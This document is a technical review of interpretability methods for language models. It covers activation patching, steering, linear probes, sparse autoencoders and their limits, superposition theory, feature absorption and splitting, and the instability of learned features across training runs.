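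In the bracket networks, Sharma and colleagues replaced an opening bracket with one of the wrong type, then patched in activations from the correct string at the closing position. Patching before the second layer's attention had almost no effect, while patching after it always restored the right answer. The later patch's success is expected, because everything the network computes after that point depends only on the patched vector. But the earlier patch's failure shows that the network retrieves the opening bracket in that attention step.

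Patching a whole activation copies all the information in it. Patching a single direction can, like erasure, change other properties too. Copying French from (2, 0) into (3, 3) along the probe's direction gives (4, 2), which has the right two units of French but only two of the original three units of dog. Researchers also have to choose the layer and position to patch, and a wrong choice can make a property look unimportant. A very flexible method for choosing what to patch can instead make an unimportant property look important. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 result that a complex enough mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to any causal account the researcher chooses.

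Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the activation:

h̃ = h + αv

Researchers have found a direction linked to refusal by subtracting a model's average activation on prompts it answers from its average on prompts it refuses. Adding or removing this direction strongly changes how often the model refuses. This shows that the direction can influence refusal, but it is weaker evidence that it does so when nobody intervenes. Suppose a later neuron computes max(0, x − 10), and x never exceeds 3 on real text. Adding 20 to x switches the neuron on and may change the output substantially, although the neuron normally plays no part in the network's behaviour. Steering is more convincing evidence when it keeps the activation within its usual range. Even then, Barez and colleagues warn that it may change several features at once or work through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

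### A neuron for French and a probe for truth

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) used probes restricted to single neurons to find the neurons for French text described earlier. Setting one of these neurons to zero raised prediction error on French text by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion, and barely changed the error on text in other languages.

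The test measures how much the model relies on one neuron. The larger model has about 524,000 MLP neurons, compared with 12,000 in the smaller one, so many others could also carry the information that a text is in French. Its total reliance on that information could be much higher than the test indicates, so the result doesn't show that the larger model uses it less.

A probe can also mix directions that the network uses with others that it doesn't. Tiwari and colleagues studied a probe for truth in Gemma 2 9B. They had told the model to give wrong answers about whether factual statements were true. Earlier interventions had shown that this kind of direction affects behaviour, so they looked for the parts of it that were responsible. They ranked SAE latents by how closely their directions matched the probe's weights, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False"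 was to them. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both lists.

Removing latents that ranked highly on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing latents that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random latents flipped 1%. Some of this difference is expected, since one of the lists already measures sensitivity. The difference was also smaller, at 12.2% against 8.5%, when the latents were chosen on half of the statements and tested on the other half. The flips didn't make the model honest, because most of them went from "True" to "False" whatever the right answer was.

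A probe's accuracy does not reliably show where in the network to intervene. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe trained to tell two tasks apart had accuracy at or near its maximum at every layer of Chameleon-7B, partly because the tasks used different words. The intervention had its largest effect at layer 5, but the probe's results gave no reason to choose that layer.

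### 593 latents for a direction that hardly matters

Much of an SAE's dictionary can represent variation that makes no difference to the output. The earlier example of 593 latents clustered around one direction comes from *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) and concerns the smallest GPT-2. Activations before layer 10 vary most along this direction, which is almost exactly that of the unusually large activations at the first token.

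Replacing the component with the one from another text, at every position after the first, changed the network's predictions by a KL divergence of only 0.01, the smallest change among the 30 directions with the most variation. An ordinary SAE still has to represent this component, because training penalises reconstruction errors in proportion to their size, whether or not they affect later layers.

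Training for the end-to-end version depends on the network's output instead:

loss = KL divergence between the two outputs + sparsity penalty

This version could get the right output by a route that the original network doesn't use, and its activations in later layers matched the original's poorly. Braun and colleagues therefore added a term that penalises differences in those layers. With this term, the SAE before layer 10 had only two latents in the cluster. In a separate comparison before layer 6, an SAE trained with the same term needed 37 active latents per token, compared with 69 for an ordinary SAE, and degraded the network's predictions slightly less.

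### Swapping parts of a concept

The J-space, which consists of sums of a few Jacobian-lens vectors, is almost the reverse case. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to talk about a concept, recorded the activation just before its reply and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split this vector into a J-space part, which was a sum of 16 lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part typically held only 6–7% of the variance.

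In the main test, the model had to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and name it. The researchers swapped the model's choice for another from the same category, using either the J-space part of the concept vectors or the remainder, scaled to the same size. The J-space part brought the new choice into the model's five most likely answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. When they also held the relevant lens readings at their original values, the remainder's effect fell to zero.

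This result is partly to be expected, because a lens vector tends to raise the score of a particular word, so swapping lens vectors should change which word the model says. A test on 90 two-step questions is more convincing because the swapped concept isn't the answer. When the model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, for example, replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. The researchers built a mean-difference direction for each unspoken concept, as one might for a probe, and divided it into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part, about 10–15% of the variance, gave the new answer on 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, which is too often to ignore, but this fell to 6% when they held the lens readings fixed.

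The lens can also show a concept that a task doesn't depend on. When Claude read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer when asked which language the passage was in, and changed its example of a famous author in that language from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But after the swap, the model could still continue the passage in fluent Spanish and detect an inserted French sentence. The pattern held in every passage tested, though there were only eight. Continuing in Spanish requires information about the language, which the model presumably gets from outside the J-space.

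### Which readouts are causal by construction

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, Naseem (2026) classifies probes, the logit lens and the tuned lens as observational methods, and steering as a causal intervention. Some newer readouts fall between the two because their definition or training includes an effect on the network's output.

| Method | What defines or trains it | What needs a separate test |
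|---|---|---|
| Probe | Agreement with labels | Whether the property affects the output at all |
| Ordinary SAE | Rebuilding the activation | Whether a latent affects the output at all |
| End-to-end SAE | The output after substitution | Whether each latent has the effect its label suggests |
| Logit lens | The activation's direct contribution to token scores | Whether later layers change or cancel that contribution |
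| Tuned lens | Matching the final prediction | Whether what it reads helped cause that prediction |
| Jacobian lens | The average effect of a small push on the output | Whether the concept matters in this prompt and task |
| Verbalizer | Target answers, or rebuilding the activation | Whether each claim is true and affects the output |
| Parameter decomposition | The output after removing components | Combinations of removals that training missed |

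Among the readouts of activations, the Jacobian lens gives the best evidence that the network uses the decoded information, because each of its vectors comes from a measured effect on the output. But that effect is averaged over other prompts, and the Spanish example shows how little the average can reveal about a particular task. The lens gives researchers a better guess than a probe does about what to swap or remove, but they still have to make the change to test whether the network uses that information.

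Parameter decomposition goes further, because every training step removes components and checks the output. Bushnaq and colleagues nevertheless used an adversary to find combinations of supposedly unimportant components whose removal ruined the model's predictions. Training on interventions makes a causal claim more credible, but only for interventions similar to those used in training.

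## Can linear methods recover everything a network stores?

Linear probes and SAE encoders both rely on weighted sums of an activation's entries. If neither finds a property, the network may not represent it, or may store it in a form that no weighted sum can recover.

Researchers often assume that the linear representation hypothesis excludes the latter, because a linear probe should be able to read a feature that the network stores as a direction. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, show that this doesn't follow. They split the hypothesis into two claims:

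linear representation: h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

linear accessibility: for every feature i, some fixed vector bᵢ makes bᵢ·h close to fᵢ

Here fᵢ is the amount of a feature and wᵢ is the direction that writes it. Substituting the first line into the second shows that bᵢ·h equals fᵢ(bᵢ·wᵢ) plus a term fⱼ(bᵢ·wⱼ) for every other active feature. These extra terms are called interference. In the earlier layer with only French and dog, the readout (1, −1) removes all the interference because the layer has as many dimensions as features. With more features than dimensions, no set of readouts can remove all of it.

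### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest example. Two features each have the value 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of each other. The layer has a single dimension and stores

h = f₁ − f₂

A ReLU readout estimates f₁ as max(0, h) and f₂ as max(0, −h). The best linear readout of f₁ is p + h/2. The table compares the two readouts when p is 0.01.

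| Active features | Probability | h | True f₁ | ReLU estimate of f₁ | Linear estimate of f₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 98.01% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Only f₁ | 0.99% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.51 |
| Only f₂ | 0.99% | −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.49 |
| Both | 0.01% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |

The ReLU readout is wrong only when both features are active, so its mean squared error is p². Each feature has variance p(1 − p), which means that the share of variance explained is

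R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

The non-linear decoder explains 89% of the variance in f₁ when p is 0.1 and 99% when p is 0.01, and this share approaches 100% as the features become rarer. The linear readout explains exactly half the variance for every p, because f₂ disturbs the estimate whenever it is active alone, which happens as often as f₁ is active alone. By the definition in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), two such rare features are in non-linear superposition, because some decoder can recover them accurately but no linear one can.

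Sharing the dimension still helps the network. If the layer stored only f₁ and always guessed 0 for f₂, the total squared error would be p, compared with 2p² for sharing. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) compares two small models, one with a linear output and one with a ReLU at the output, and finds superposition only in the second.

A linear probe detects whether f₁ is active much better than one would expect from the 50% figure. The rule "f₁ is active if h is above 0.5" makes the same mistakes as the ReLU readout. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) distinguishes features that a flat boundary can separate from features whose value a linear formula recovers with a small error on every input. The second property is stronger and lets a single MLP layer compute "f₁ and f₂" from the activation. Separability alone doesn't guarantee this. In this example, the layer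 can't compute "f₁ and f₂" because h is 0 both when the two features are active and when neither is.

### How wide a layer has to be

For larger layers, let m be the number of dimensions, N the number of features the layer stores, k the largest number active at once, and ε the error we allow in each estimate. Features take values between −1 and 1. Ignoring constants, which depend on ε for the linear readouts, the main results are:

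| Readout | Width | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed linear map | k² log N is enough; (k²/log k) log(N/k) is necessary | Every estimate is within ε, for every combination of up to k features |
| Sparse optimisation | k log(N/k) is enough | Exact recovery of every combination of up to k features |
| One fixed linear map, with random directions | k log N is enough | Every estimate is within ε with high probability, for any one combination chosen in advance |

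Garg and colleagues proved the linear result in the first row. Random directions in m dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√m. In the worst case, the errors from all k active features have the same sign and add up to about k/√m. Keeping this total below ε takes about k²/ε² dimensions, and the extra factor of log N is needed because some pairs of directions overlap more than is typical. Garg and colleagues also proved that no other choice of writing and reading directions does much better, at least when k is small compared with N.

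Garg and colleagues' lower bound still holds if the readout only has to detect whether a feature is on or off, so adding a bias and a ReLU doesn't help much. This is consistent with the one-dimensional example, where the ReLU readout was accurate on average but got one combination wrong, because Garg and colleagues require the readout to succeed on every combination.

Sparse optimisation looks for the list of features that reproduces the activation with the least total activity:

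minimise |f₁| + |f₂| + |f₃| + …, subject to f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + … = h

Sparse optimisation needs fewer dimensions than a linear map because it estimates all the features together and can account for their overlaps. Its guarantee comes from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a million features, 100 of them active. The formulas give about 920 dimensions for sparse optimisation and 20,000 for a linear map, while a typical transformer has 4,096. These figures assume that the unknown constants in the formulas equal 1, so they can't show which features a real network makes accessible.

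Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, argues that the worst case is too pessimistic. With random directions, some overlaps raise an estimate and others lower it, so the total error is usually closer to √(k/m) than to k/√m. The last row of the table therefore has no quadratic term. But the guarantee covers one combination of features at a time, so a linear readout may still fail on some combinations.

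All these theorems concern idealised layers, where the feature directions are either designed or random and the activation is exactly a sum of features, perhaps plus some noise. Sparse optimisation also requires the directions as input. In a trained language model, the directions are usually unknown, so it's hard to check whether the theorems apply.

### Solving for one input at a time

In the SAE example, the layer stores French along (1, 0), dog along (−0.6, 0.8) and formal letter along (−0.6, −0.8). Four units of French and five of dog produce the activation (1, 4), from which the encoder recovered only 0.5 units of French and 2.1 of dog. The encoder calculates each latent separately, so it couldn't correct for the overlap between the two directions.

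A per-input solver corrects itself in steps. It starts with every amount at zero and measures how far the unexplained part of the activation points along each direction. Then it changes each amount by half of that measurement, replaces negative amounts with zero and repeats. Leaving out the sparsity penalty, which would lower the amounts slightly, it proceeds like this:

| Step | French | Dog | Formal letter | Still unexplained |
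|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (1, 4) |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0 | (1.28, 2.96) |
| 2 | 1.14 | 2.10 | 0 | (1.12, 2.32) |
| 20 | 3.95 | 4.95 | 0 | (0.02, 0.04) |

An SAE replaces this search with one learned formula that it applies to every input, which researchers call amortisation. The amortisation gap is the accuracy this loses compared with the best sparse code for each input. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) states that the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every activation. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that an encoder made of one linear map and a simple nonlinearity must have a gap, even where compressed sensing can solve the problem.

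No solver can recover information that the layer has lost. For example, six units of French, five of dog and five of formal letter add up to (0, 0), the same activation that an input with none of the three produces.

### Combinations that training left out

A readout can be perfect on its training data and still fail when familiar concepts occur in a new combination. Suppose the training text has French passages about dogs and formal letters about dogs, but no formal letters in French. The readout max(0, h₁ + 0.75h₂) gives the correct amount of French for all of this text. But a letter with four units of French and five of formality produces the activation (1, −4), so the readout is max(0, 1 − 3) = 0 instead of 4. The solver above would recover both amounts.

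Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran a larger version of this test on artificial data. They mixed features through a random matrix and asked whether feature 1 was above 0.5. Whenever feature 1 was active, the other active features came from the first half of the list in training and from the second half in testing.

A per-input solver that knew the true directions was right about 97% of the time on the new combinations, at every size from 50 to 10,000 features, so the information was recoverable. With 100 features, ten of them active, represented in 47 dimensions, a linear probe reached 68%, and classifiers trained on SAE codes did worse. A classical method that learns directions by alternately solving for the codes and updating the directions reached 88%. More training data didn't bring the SAEs up to that level.

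To test whether the SAEs' one-pass encoders were the main cause, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with the per-input solver. The match between recovered and true features hardly improved. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it generally stayed between 0.15 and 0.4, compared with 0.75 to 0.95 for the classical method. Most of the SAEs had learned the wrong directions, which a better solver can't correct. TopK SAEs learned good directions with 100 features, but not with 5,000. In the abstract published in the conference proceedings, Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute the problem to the encoder, but these experiments are better evidence that the dictionary is the bottleneck.

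Sparse coding also has trouble learning the dictionary as the number of features grows. With 5,000 features, the directions learned by the classical method had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones, and at large sizes a linear probe beat it on the new combinations. Sparse coding is also slower than an SAE, because its solver typically needs 100 to 300 steps per input and an SAE needs one. Vompa uses a compromise, an SAE that refines its first estimate over several rounds, but this still requires a good dictionary.

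### Circles and curves

Some features, such as the circle of weekdays, need more than one direction to represent them. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports circles for days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. The paper calls a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might split into independent parts, but the two coordinates of a point on a circle don't, because each restricts the other. Intervening on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B changed the models' answers to questions about adding days or months, so these models appear to use the circles to calculate.

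Linear methods can still read values stored on a circle, because the circle lies in a plane and two weighted sums give each point's coordinates. If the days of the week are evenly spaced around the circle, a readout along Monday's direction gives 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and less for the other days. A threshold of 0.8 then separates Monday from every other day, but the 0.62 for Tuesday reflects its closeness to Monday on the circle, not a partial presence of Monday.

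SAEs tend to break such shapes into pieces. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) describe two clean ways an SAE can represent a shape. A small group of latents can span the whole shape and all be active at every point on it, or each latent can cover one stretch. The sparsity penalty favours the second, because fewer latents are active at once. In practice, the researchers found a mixture of the two, in which many redundant latents cover overlapping stretches.

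This makes individual latents hard to interpret, and steering with one of them can push the activation off the curve. Engels and colleagues recovered the circles by grouping latents with similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues found that similar directions aren't always enough to identify a group, so they looked instead at which latents tend to be active together or to exclude each other.

Splitting the weekday circle into one latent per day may be a reasonable description, although it leaves out the days' order. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether points between two days carry meaning in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved an early-layer activation around the circle in equal steps, the output changed little near each day and quickly in between. Sentences that gave one of 22 times, such as "It was {time} on {day}", shifted the activation by at most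 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days were at least 44° apart. Adding "very rainy" had a similar effect. Steering along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted, and activations from natural text also fell into seven clusters. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle.

Counts may be a better example of a continuous curve. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks text into lines of fixed width. The model represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position on a curve, and sparse features divide that curve into ranges. Attention heads then twist the curve to estimate how much room is left. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports a similar shape in Llama 3.1 8B, where the average activations for each count form something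 like a helix. Two of its coordinates rotate as the count rises, while a third increases almost steadily, so even a single weighted sum of the activations gives a rough count.

### Why linear probes still work

Linear probes remain accurate on many practical concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that classical sparse coding beat a linear probe by only 0.2 percentage points on average across eight text-classification datasets with Gemma 2 2B. These datasets don't hold out combinations of concepts, so they don't test whether the failure on artificial data also occurs in real text.

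The bell-curve approximation that Vompa uses for interference helps explain how probes can do well in a crowded layer. Suppose 100 of a million features are active, each with the value 1, and their directions are random in 4,096 dimensions. Interference adds an error with a standard deviation of √(100/4,096), or about 0.16, to each readout. With a threshold of 0.5, a probe for one inactive feature gives a false alarm on about 0.07% of inputs, which is good enough for many purposes. Applying the same threshold to all million features would give nearly 700 false alarms on every input, in addition to the 100 active features. Linear readouts can therefore be good at detecting a chosen concept but poor at listing everything in an activation.

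Real features don't have random directions, which can also help linear methods recover them. Vompa notes that concepts that often occur together, such as Christmas and December, may have similar directions, so that each strengthens the reading of the other. This could also make an unusual combination such as "Christmas in July" harder to read.

Making features linearly accessible first also helps a network use them, because neurons and attention heads start by taking weighted sums. Gurnee and colleagues found an example in Claude's line-breaking, where the curved estimates end up arranged so that a linear boundary separates "break the line" from "continue". But a transformer can do this over many layers. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out iterative sparse decoding, so a network could store features too densely for a linear probe to read at one layer and recover them at a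 later one. The proof doesn't show that trained language models do this.

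## Is there one correct set of features to discover?

Unsupervised discovery is most valuable if the structure it finds is actually in the network. If an SAE learns different latents whenever its random initialization or dictionary size changes, some of those latents probably reflect the SAE's setup rather than the network.

### Why unlabelled data can't settle it

As Locatello and colleagues proved for the β-VAE, unlabelled data gives no reason to prefer a code with separate coordinates for size and position over a rotated code that mixes them, because a decoder can rotate the code back and produce the same pictures.

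The theorem covers any independent continuous coordinates, not just those that follow a bell curve. You can stretch each coordinate until it follows a bell curve, rotate the result and then undo the stretching. The new coordinates have the same distribution as the originals, but each depends on all of the originals.

SAEs are trained to use few latents at a time, which can favor one set of directions over another that reconstructs the activations equally well. If a layer stores French along (1, 0) and dog along (0, 1), an SAE with those directions needs one latent for a French passage that doesn't mention dogs. An SAE with both directions rotated by 45° needs two.

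*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves a general uniqueness result. Suppose every activation is a sum of at most K out of M feature directions, the directions don't overlap too much, and the inputs thoroughly cover every combination of K features. Then no other dictionary of size M can rebuild all the activations exactly with K or fewer latents per input, and a smaller dictionary needs at least 2K latents on some inputs. So in principle there can be one correct set of features. But real concepts don't occur in every combination, and an SAE may not find the best dictionary.

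### Absorption

Hierarchical features violate the condition about combinations, because every passage about a labrador is also about a dog. Suppose the dog feature lies along (1, 0) and the labrador feature along (0, 1). A passage about a poodle produces the activation (1, 0), and one about a labrador produces (1, 1). Both dictionaries below reconstruct these activations perfectly.

| Dictionary | Directions of its two latents | Values for the poodle | Values for the labrador | Total activity for the labrador |
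|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Absorbing | (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

An L1 penalty increases with total activity, so training favors the absorbing dictionary. Its first latent can compute h₁ − h₂, which is 1 for the poodle and 0 for the labrador. Someone who looked at the passages where this latent is active would label it "dogs" and never learn that it misses labradors. TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, but absorption still helps them, because using one latent for the labrador frees another for something else in the passage.

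Shi and colleagues give a more general form of this calculation, from David Chanin and colleagues. They note that it doesn't depend on superposition, because the two feature directions are at right angles.

Chanin and colleagues found a real case in Gemma 2 2B. One latent was active on words beginning with S but not on "short", which had its own latent. When they removed the "short" latent, the score for the correct first letter fell by more than 6 relative to the other letters, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. Removing only the "begins with S" direction from the "short" latent eliminated the effect. The information about the first letter had evidently moved into the "short" latent.

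Dorrell (2026) argues in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that this follows from the training objective. At an optimum of the basic loss, one latent can't be active only when another is, unless the two point in the same direction. Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents in an SAE for GPT-2 and found no violations on text like the SAE's training data. So the lack of a "dog" latent that covers all breeds is not evidence that the network lacks a general concept of dogs.

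### Splitting

An SAE can also divide one feature into several latents. Suppose passages about dogs produce the activation (10, 1) or (10, −1), where the second entry is noise. A single latent along (1, 0) with the value 10 leaves a squared error of 1, so with λ = 1 the loss is 1 + 10 = 11. If the SAE instead has one latent pointing at each activation, only one is active per passage, with the value 10.05 and no error, so the loss is 10.05. Training therefore favors splitting "dog" into two latents that differ only in noise.

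Makelov and colleagues found a more extreme case, which Shi and colleagues recount. They drew points from two round clouds in 100 dimensions, so there were only two features to find. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two for every penalty weight they tried up to about 7. Overfitting can't explain this, because they built the 1,000 latents without using the data. They also found that the smallest GPT-2 had a two-valued property of word position spread over at least ten latents, which were active on small, mostly separate sets of prompts with no obvious meaning.

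Dorrell shows that under an L1 penalty this splitting can continue almost indefinitely. If an activation consists of 3 units of one latent and 4 of another at right angles to it, the total activity is 7. A new latent pointing in the direction of the activation would represent it with a total activity of only 5. With enough latents, the SAE can minimise its loss by giving each distinct direction in the data its own latent. SAEs with very few latents have the opposite problem and merge features that often occur together.

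Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by training small groups of latents to rebuild the activation on their own. If the smallest group contains only the "dog" latent, the faithful version rebuilds the labrador's (1, 1) as (1, 0), for a squared error of 1. The absorbing version returns (0, 0), for an error of 2, so training now favours the faithful one. Shi and colleagues describe a benchmark of more than 200 SAEs in which increasing the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000 worsened absorption for every design except Matryoshka. But the nesting imposes a hierarchy on the latents, so finding a hierarchy among them doesn't show that the network has it.

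### Different runs, different latents

If SAEs find the network's own features, two training runs should find the same ones. To test this, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same text in the same order and changed only the random starting weights in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other and counted the pair as shared if both their reading directions and their writing directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where identical directions score 1 and unrelated directions score near 0.

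The two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 latents, shared only 30% of them. A smaller pair for Pythia 160M shared 42%. Among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Some unmatched latents were easy to interpret, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The most similar latent in the other SAE responded to fragments of longer words. A single run therefore misses concepts that another run would find.

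How many latents SAEs share depends on their design and training. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more latents than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs for GPT-2 found more than 90% of latents in common. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it.

More training data also increases agreement, but reconstruction scores barely reflect this. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that closely matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, while reconstruction was close to the reference's at both sizes. The paper also proves that more data eventually brings the latents into agreement if, among other conditions,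 the loss has a single best set of features and training finds it. Absorption and splitting are reasons to doubt that this set would be the features the network itself uses.

Changing the dictionary size also raises the question of whether latents are basic units at all. Shi and colleagues describe a test in which Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 writing directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The second SAE had only 2,304 latents, with about four active at a time, but it explained 55% of the variance in those directions. Many latents therefore look like combinations. For example, a latent for French cooking might combine "French" and "food". The test used only the SAE's weights, so it can't show whether the network treats the combination as one unit or several.

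### Missing features that are known to exist

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so we can't tell which SAE is wrong when two disagree. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used artificial activations made from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at once. Each SAE had the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. A BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent.

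A plain TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the directions from the same data, so the data contained enough information to find them and the failure came from particular designs. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK's recovery fell to 43% and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the features they recovered were among the most common.

A dictionary can reconstruct activations well but recover the underlying features poorly, because many dictionaries can rebuild the same activations. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, analyse an idealised loss with one feature active at a time and no sparsity penalty. They show that when latents outnumber features, some solutions have zero error but recover none of the features.

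### Random directions that pass the usual tests

The nearly random SAEs mentioned earlier, which scored close to trained ones, come from a second set of experiments by Korznikov and colleagues. In one control, they froze the writing directions at random values and trained only the rest of the SAE. In another, they trained the directions too, but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting value at 0.8 or higher.

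The controls scored 0.87 on an automatic check of the latents' labels, and ordinary SAEs scored 0.90. The table gives other results for BatchTopK SAEs in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, with ranges that cover two ways of choosing the random directions.

| Test | Trained normally | Directions kept near random | Directions fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.43–0.57 |
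| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.67–0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55–0.56 |

High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has learned the right directions, but the control with nearly random directions still leaves room for learning. A direction that must keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can turn by 37°. That is enough to reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a feature unrelated to the starting direction, which is a very strong match in a layer with 2,304 dimensions. SAEs with completely fixed directions are a cleaner control, and they did much worse at reconstruction and editing. Korznikov and colleagues present the work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

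### Evidence for shared structure

Harder tests do separate trained SAEs from random ones. Makelov and colleagues tested whether editing a few latents in GPT-2 could reproduce the effect of patching in an activation from another prompt. SAEs with fixed random directions did markedly worse than trained ones, according to a survey by Shi and colleagues. The survey also covers a study of models trained on chess games, where the true state of the board is known. The best SAEs scored 0.85 at reconstructing the board, compared with 0.01 for SAEs trained on a copy of the model with random weights. The SAEs had clearly captured something the model learned, although linear probes trained with labels scored 0.98.

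Different runs may learn different individual latents that still cover the same space. Two SAEs could describe the same ten-dimensional subspace with differently rotated directions, like the two codes for size and position. Gerasimov and colleagues, as summarised by Shi and colleagues, found that unstable latents contributed little to reconstruction or prediction and mostly responded to rare surface patterns. Together, though, these latents occupied subspaces that reappeared from run to run. For such latents, interpreting the subspace would be safer than labelling each direction.

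Peng and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for a common set of features. Their theory predicts that a small SAE learns the most common features and that larger ones keep these while adding rarer ones. They tested this on two models that turn a text into a single vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match in every larger SAE, again with cosine similarity of at least 0.7. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, whereas the directions found by PCA overlapped by at most 15%, with a median of 1%.

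They also found that a lost general feature can return. As the dictionary grew, the best latent for text beginning with "a" first got worse at detecting it, as expected from splitting, then improved again at the largest sizes. This seems to contradict Dorrell's prediction of endless splitting, but the two theories use different sparsity rules. Peng and colleagues let each input activate a fixed number of latents without a penalty, so a labrador passage can activate both "dog" and "labrador". Under an L1 penalty, activating the second latent always increases the penalty. In their experiments, the dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many latents per input as the largest ones. Some splitting may therefore come from setting the sparsity too strictly.

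These results are encouraging, but it's unclear how far they extend to the activations inside chatbots, where the 30% figure for Llama comes from. SAEs can also agree because they started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that this was true of every SAE in the first Gemma Scope collection, which probably inflated the agreement an earlier report found between latents in neighbouring layers. Parameter decomposition offers some independent support, since the number of active subcomponents stayed steady when researchers made more subcomponents available.

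Many uses of SAEs don't require a unique set of features. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an SAE as a useful way of dividing up the activations instead of a complete list of what the model uses. If a researcher uses a latent to find a hidden behaviour and then confirms it with other tests, it hardly matters that another run would have missed that latent. But some researchers have hoped to list every feature of a model and use the list to show that the model will never lie. The instability is a serious problem for that goal, because a feature missing from one dictionary may appear in the next. Training several SAEs and looking for latents that recur is a sensible precaution. In the Pythia experiments, latents found in more runs were also easier to interpret on average.

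### Do labels avoid the problem?

Labels remove some of the ambiguity. If a researcher labels pictures by size, training a probe on those labels does not favor the rotated coordinates, which mix size with position. If the positive examples for "dog" include labradors, a probe that misses them gets a worse score, whereas SAE training does not penalize absorption in this way.

A few labels may help an SAE find features that nobody labelled. Tang and colleagues tied some latents to known directions during training, which they call feature anchoring. On artificial data, this raised a TopK SAE's recovery of the remaining features from 84.9% to 87.6%. On CLIP image embeddings, they used the average embedding of each image class as a stand-in for a true feature. Anchoring 30 latents to such averages raised recovery from zero to 24%. The second result is harder to interpret because the anchors and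 the supposed true features came from the same labels. The averages for similar classes may also resemble each other, so one anchor could count as a match for several classes.

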